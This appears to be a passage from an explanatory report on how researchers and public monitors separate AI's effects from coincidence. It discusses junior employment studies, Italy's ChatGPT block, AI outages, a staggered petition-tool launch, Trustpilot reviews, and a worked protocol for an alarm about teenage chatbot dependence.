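Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the payroll data and got the opposite result. By 2025, the estimate for AI was −1.06 on its own and −1.52 when they included remote work, while the estimate for remote work went from −0.32 to +0.59. They used the same two exposure measures as Lambert and Schindler, so a poor measure of AI exposure can't be the only reason remote work outweighed AI in the first comparison.

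The difference may come from how each study defines "junior". The payroll study uses age, while seniority in Lambert and Schindler's data is inferred from job titles and work histories in profiles that people may rewrite or be slow to update. The payroll sample also covers only firms in one country.

The payroll estimates are all relative to 2019. The joint estimate for AI was already −0.59 in 2018 and −0.64 in 2022, both statistically significant, even though ChatGPT did not exist in 2018 and was available for only about a month of 2022. Some of the −1.52 in 2025 probably reflects whatever made those earlier years differ from 2019.

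### Records from other countries and agencies

Danish data allow an unusually direct test because researchers linked surveys about AI use to official employment records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the American payroll data, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary. But changes in employment at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. This counts against AI as the main cause of the pattern in Denmark. Encouragement is a rough measure of AI use, though, because people also use chatbots at firms that don't encourage it.

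*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues that found a decline among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. A German study by Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between exposure and young people's employment, but it wasn't statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession. Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. These are only expectations, and the managers' plans may change.

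Evidence from official US records is also mixed. A study by Tucker at the US Census Bureau found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have begun earlier. These records cover far more employers than ADP's data, but they classify workers by industry rather than occupation.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly household survey to examine the summer of 2026, when AI was more widespread at work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed did not change this result. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations with more remote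 work.

Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. If graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other jobs, the gap between occupations will widen while unemployment stays the same. Those graduates may still be worse off, for example if they earn less or don't use their training.

### What data on AI adoption could settle

Both sides agree that fewer young people are entering AI-exposed jobs and that some of the causes predate ChatGPT, but they disagree about why the decline has continued. AI is a weak explanation for the decline in 2022, when hardly any firms used it, and a more plausible one for its widening since 2024. None of these studies can determine how much of the decline is due to AI, because their data show which jobs AI could affect but not which firms use it.

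Frank and colleagues call for records that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Current datasets lack this link. ADP's records include each worker's age, occupation and start date, but the firms are anonymous to the researchers, who therefore can't add information about each firm's use of AI. Lambert and Schindler's data show which firms offered remote work but not which ones adopted AI.

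The closest existing attempt is a study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, who identified firms adopting AI by their job adverts for staff to integrate it. Junior employment at those firms fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. However, Frank and colleagues point out that overall junior employment in the same data had already levelled off in mid-2022. An advert for an AI specialist also shows only that a firm wanted to adopt AI, and this method misses firms that bought ready-made tools.

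A better dataset would record when each team in a firm began to use AI and how heavily, perhaps from software licences and usage logs. It would also include monthly hires by age and occupation, and how many days staff worked from home. Researchers could then compare firms where everybody works on site. If those that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds and similar firms without AI did not, remote work could not explain the difference. Researchers could also estimate the effect of remote work separately by comparing firms that had not adopted AI but differed in how much their staff worked from home. If hiring fell at each firm only after its own adoption date, a national change in interest rates would also be an unlikely cause.

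However, firms that adopt AI differ from others in ways that can affect hiring. A struggling company might buy AI tools and freeze hiring to save money, while a fast-growing one might do neither. Researchers would therefore need adoption dates that had little to do with a firm's prospects, as with the contract reviews in the study of GitHub's coding assistant. They would also need records from nearly all employers to follow the young people whom adopters didn't hire. If other firms hired them instead, comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate the total loss of jobs.

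## How can a monitor tell AI's effect from coincidence?

Governments, technical faults and product launches sometimes change people's access to AI on a date those people did not choose. Researchers can then compare how outcomes changed for the people affected with how they changed for similar people who weren't, a method economists call difference-in-differences. This removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday or a rise in interest rates.

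### Italy's four-week block

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April. Programmers in neighbouring countries could use it throughout.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. This was the only statistically significant result among the 16 main estimates (four measures, two groups of users and two periods). At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one (16 × 0.05 = 0.8).

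A year later the researchers replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users, broader measures of output, and four working days on either side of the block. They found no overall effect on output, but less experienced users, meaning those with accounts opened since 2017, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have slowed beginners by giving them faulty answers they couldn't recognise, or by distracting them.

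*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole block. Output fell by 6.4% when Italians lost access. Beginners' output had benefited most from ChatGPT, which is the opposite of the four-day result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different comparison countries and different measures. Analysing only the first four days of the longer dataset could show how much the window matters.

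### Outages

Outages are shorter than the Italian block but much more frequent. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services. He compared the outage dates with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where programs trade cryptocurrency automatically. Anyone can see when an account releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade.

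On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level. It was 0.82 the next day, 0.66 the day after that, and 1.23 three days after the outage, apparently because some of the delayed programs came out then. Measuring only the first day would give a loss of 33%, but the average loss over the four days was about 15%. The rebound is uncertain, since its 95% range runs from 0.90 to 1.69.

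Outages seem to affect investors too. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) put the fall in trading volume among small investors at 5.6%.

An outage helps researchers identify AI's effect only if they have something to compare it with. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, examined Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found signs of emotional attachment and practical reliance. Like posts about the Character.AI outage, these discussions can't show how common such reactions were.

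### Why a short shock can miss a long-run effect

People find ways around a short interruption. In the first version of the Italian study, the share of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day of the block. GitHub's own coding assistant remained available. The studies therefore measured the effect of losing one tool on people who did not regain access to it.

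People may also keep what they have learned from AI when it is unavailable. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. An outage study of those agents would show almost no effect, even though AI had made them faster.

When people depend on an AI product, the short-run effect of losing it can even be the opposite of the long-run effect. A teenager who loses a companion chatbot for a day may feel worse that day, as a smoker does without cigarettes, but this would not show that the chatbot had been good for him. A day without it also would not restore friendships he had neglected for a year.

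Share prices could capture longer-term effects, because investors care about future profits. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed firms by around 9% during Italy's block of ChatGPT. However, investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter regulation of technology in general, so the 9% need not reflect the value of four weeks' access to ChatGPT.

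### A launch that reached Australia late

Companies often launch a feature in some countries before others. Change.org, a petition website, added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. After months of testing, it launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, 11 weeks before it did so in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australian petitions to estimate what would have happened in the other three countries without the tool.

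The tool lengthened the median petition by 53.6 words, or 49%. Petitions also became 23% more similar to one another on a measure of meaning. Independent raters judged petitions from writers with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

But the petitions did not do better. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% range of −6.4 to +1.3. The study therefore can't show whether the tool did harm, but it makes an improvement of more than about 1.3 points unlikely. Tracking only the text would have shown a large effect of AI on the writing, but that would not have been evidence that petitioners gained from it.

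A launch can also attract different users. Corpus and colleagues found no clear change in the number of people writing petitions. They also compared the first and second petitions of 4,611 people who had written more than one. The second petition was 39% longer among people who gained access to the tool between the two, compared with 6% to 7% longer among people whose access had not changed. This supports the main result on length.

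The evidence on outcomes is weaker. Among writers who gained access to AI between their first and second petitions, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second, which Corpus and colleagues treat as a sign that AI access is associated with worse outcomes. But the odds fell by 34% among people who had access both times, so second petitions may do worse than first ones with or without AI.

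### Verified and unverified reviews

A comparison group can also come from the same website. Trustpilot, which hosts reviews of businesses, marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed purchase or other experience. Unverified reviews are much easier to fake. Suppose a better language model comes out, and unverified reviews of a group of firms rise from 100 a day to 130 while verified reviews rise from 100 to 110:

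(130 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 20

The verified reviews suggest that 10 of the 30 extra unverified reviews would have appeared anyway. A researcher would attribute the other 20 to AI if Trustpilot had not changed how it filters fake reviews.

That proviso matters because the filter mainly affects unverified reviews, so comparing them with verified reviews doesn't cancel out a change in the filter. In this example, though, such a change could explain only part of the rise. Trustpilot has reported flagging about 6% of unverified reviews as fake. If it removed that share, people must have submitted about 106 reviews for 100 to appear. With the same 10% growth as verified reviews, they would now submit about 117. If Trustpilot switched the filter off completely, all 117 would appear, but that would account for only 7 of the 20.

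Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, applied this design to 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared the week before with the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models. They found no robust change in the number of reviews, but the share of unverified reviews with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. They suspect that firms were using AI to attack competitors.

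A very small change in filtering could produce shifts of this size. Suppose people submit 1,000 unverified reviews and the filter removes 60. Of the 940 left, 564 (60%) give five stars and 282 (30%) give one. Now the filter gets slightly better at recognising fake praise and removes another 11 five-star reviews. The shares become

five stars: 553/929 = 59.5%

one star: 282/929 = 30.4%

Both shifts are about as large as those in the study, although nobody has written an extra negative review.

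Lerman and colleagues call a change in Trustpilot's filtering "a major alternative explanation", because their data include only the reviews that Trustpilot left online. They consider AI-written attacks more likely, because firms probably react to a new model faster than platforms do, and because the effects were strongest for firms with the fewest and the most reviews, whereas a general change in filtering should affect all firms. But Trustpilot says automated systems catch about 82% of the fakes it removes, and such systems could react within days to a burst of AI-written praise. Researchers could test directly for a change in filtering if Trustpilot published how many reviews it removed each day, by star rating.

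### Three checks on a comparison

Researchers can test a suspected effect in places where it should be absent, and where it should be stronger.

| Check | Expected result if AI is the cause | What it helps to rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | No change in something AI should not affect | A change to the whole platform or population | A rival cause that affects only the outcome being studied |
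| False date | No effect when the analysis uses a date on which nothing happened | Seasonal patterns, existing trends and a faulty method | Another event on the real date |
| Dose-response | A larger effect where AI use changed more | A cause unrelated to the amount of AI use | A confounder that rises with AI use |

As a control, the first version of the Italian study used GitHub actions that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project. These hardly changed during the block, so Italians had not simply stayed away from GitHub. In Wu's study, existing programs kept trading at 99% of their usual rate during AI outages, so a general blockchain fault is an unlikely explanation. Wu also found no fall in the number of accounts releasing programs of any kind, most of which had nothing to do with trading. That is a weaker control, because developers may use AI to write those programs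 too.

Kreitmeir and Raschky tested two false start dates for the block, one about a week early and one before Easter in 2022. They found almost no significant effects on either date, which is evidence against a normal pre-Easter pattern. But two false dates are few, and a method that gave false alarms 30% of the time would pass both tests about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). A stronger test would use 99 false dates. If all the dates were comparable, the real one would show the largest effect by chance only about 1 time in 100.

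A dose-response check is most convincing when people don't choose their own dose. Heavy chatbot users choose theirs, but traders don't choose how long an outage lasts. Wu's model measures the dose in hours, and its estimate for an eight-hour outage implies that each hour cuts releases by about 5% (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.67). However, the model assumes that every hour has the same proportional effect. To test that assumption, Wu would have to estimate the effects of short and long outages separately.

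Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more for companies that had just released news, when investors presumably had most use for ChatGPT. Trustpilot ratings shifted after new models came out but not after price cuts, although both should have made fake reviews easier to produce. Lerman and colleagues infer that quality matters more than price to people who fake reviews.

None of these checks would rule out a rival cause that is closely correlated with AI exposure, as remote work is in studies of junior hiring. To separate the two effects, a monitor also has to measure the rival cause.

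### A working protocol

The people who run a monitor should make most of their decisions before they see an alarming chart. Otherwise they can choose the measure, the dates or the comparison group that makes the alarm look most convincing. A practical protocol has six steps:

1. Name the harm and the exact quantity to measure. "Teenage dependence" is too vague.
2. Choose the ground truth, and decide who will collect it and how often.
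3. Keep a dated log of platform changes and save copies of the data.
4. Set an alarm threshold. It should allow for repeated testing, and the trace should already have beaten a simple baseline on past data.
5. Require a second source that would not be wrong for the same reason as the first.
6. Write down which actions each level of evidence would justify.

For the third step, *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026) provides a reporting checklist for research on changing platforms. The paper reviews 2,139 contributions to a conference on social media research. Of those from 2007 to 2011, 35.2% mentioned blogs, compared with 0.9% of those from 2022 to 2026. A monitor that runs for many years will probably have to change platforms too, and will need to track the old and new platforms together for a time.

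### An alarm about teenagers

Suppose a health agency wants to monitor chatbot dependence in a country with 2 million teenagers aged 13 to 17. It counts teenagers as dependent if, in the past three months, they tried and failed to cut down on a chatbot and lost sleep or missed school because of it. The agency surveys 5,000 randomly chosen teenagers every three months and uses the results as ground truth. Between surveys, it counts forum posts in which teenagers describe failed attempts to quit.

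In March the number of posts about chatbots rises from 200 a month to 300 and passes the alarm threshold. The agency first checks its negative control, posts about losing sleep over video games, which have risen from 400 to 480. Relative to these, posts about chatbots have risen by 25% (1.50/1.20 = 1.25). The log shows no changes to the forum, but a television documentary about chatbot addiction came out in late February and may have encouraged teenagers to post about a problem they already had. The documentary could also have prompted more calls to a helpline, so a rise in calls would not be independent confirmation.

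The next survey finds 130 dependent teenagers, up from 100 in the previous one. The share has risen from 2.0% to 2.6%, which implies 12,000 more dependent teenagers nationally, with a 95% range from almost none to about 24,000. The agency chose the participants at random, so the documentary could not affect who was asked, but it could make teenagers more willing to admit a problem. Clinical interviews with some of them would help to check this.

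The agency still doesn't know the cause. It learns that a popular companion app began sending late-night messages in January, but only in regions with half the country's teenagers. In the survey, the number of dependent teenagers rose from 48 to 70 in those regions and from 52 to 60 elsewhere:

(70 − 48) − (60 − 52) = 14

The standard error of this figure is about √(48 + 70 + 52 + 60), or 15, so chance could easily explain it. To have an 80% probability of detecting an effect this size, each survey would need about 22,500 teenagers in each half of the country. The company could more cheaply switch the messages off for a random half of its teenage users and compare the two groups.

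The agency's plan might link evidence to action like this:

| Evidence | Action it justifies |
|---|---|
| The number of posts passes the threshold | Read a sample of posts, check the log and compare the negative controls |
| The rise survives those checks | Bring the next survey forward, ask the company for data and tell doctors what to look for |
| The survey confirms that dependence has risen | Pay for more support, publish the finding and ask companies for cheap, reversible protections |
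| A trial or a sound natural experiment identifies the late-night messages as a cause | Require the company to stop sending them to teenagers, and set a date to review the rule |

In the example, the agency has reached the third level. These levels apply to policy for the whole population, but if a post suggests that a particular child is in danger, someone should try to get help immediately.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of false alarms

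Waiting for proof can leave thousands of teenagers without help, while a false alarm can waste money or take away something that many of them find useful. A simple rule is to act if

probability that the alarm is right × harm prevented > cost of acting

Suppose a measure would prevent 10 units of harm if the alarm is right and none if it is wrong. A reminder to take a break at night costs 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being right. Banning teenagers from the app costs 8 units, including the loss to those it helps, so it requires more than 80%. (For simplicity, both measures prevent the same amount of harm.)

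The chance that an alarm is right depends on how often the harm really increases. Suppose dependence rises in 10 out of 100 quarters, and the monitor detects 80% of these rises and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. It will sound 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so an alarm has a 47% chance of being right, which is high enough to justify the reminder but not the ban.

If a second source is equally accurate and its errors are independent, both sources will raise an alarm together in 6.4 quarters with a real rise and 0.9 without one. When both do, the chance that dependence has risen is 88%. But if the same events, such as a documentary, cause every false alarm in both sources, the second source adds almost nothing.

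Even a probability of 88% would not justify the ban, because banning the app helps only if the app caused the rise. If there is a 60% chance that it did, the relevant probability is 0.88 × 0.60, or 53%. The agency should introduce the reminder at once and meanwhile investigate the cause. For a severe and irreversible harm, such as suicide, the possible benefit of acting is much larger, so a lower probability would justify a measure with serious drawbacks.

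Another drawback of public warnings is that they raise the capture rate. The agency could mistake the extra posts for a worsening problem and issue another warning. It should therefore judge later changes by the survey and keep the survey questions the same.

### How existing efforts compare

Existing monitors cover parts of this protocol. The monitor of ChatGPT posts on Reddit limits false alarms but has no ground truth to check its results against. The Stanford payroll dashboard does have ground truth, but it can't show what caused a change.

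Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a set of survey questions, updated every two months, about how AI is spreading, how much people trust it, and what they think of its effects. The questions cover some uses that could carry higher risks, such as asking AI for personal advice. When asked whom they trusted to act in their best interest, people ranked chatbots second only to their family doctor.

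These surveys can reveal public concerns that no platform records, but they mostly measure perceptions. One question is whether people know anyone who has lost a job to automation. If 1,000 people lose their jobs and each has 100 acquaintances, up to 100,000 others could truthfully say yes. The answers would also depend on whether those workers blamed automation, and they could be wrong about the cause.

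Jackson presents the indicators partly as an early warning of social and political tension, and measuring perceptions suits that purpose. If the same surveys also asked about dependence, they could provide a second source of evidence when posts raise an alarm, but showing that chatbots were responsible would still take a trial or a natural experiment.
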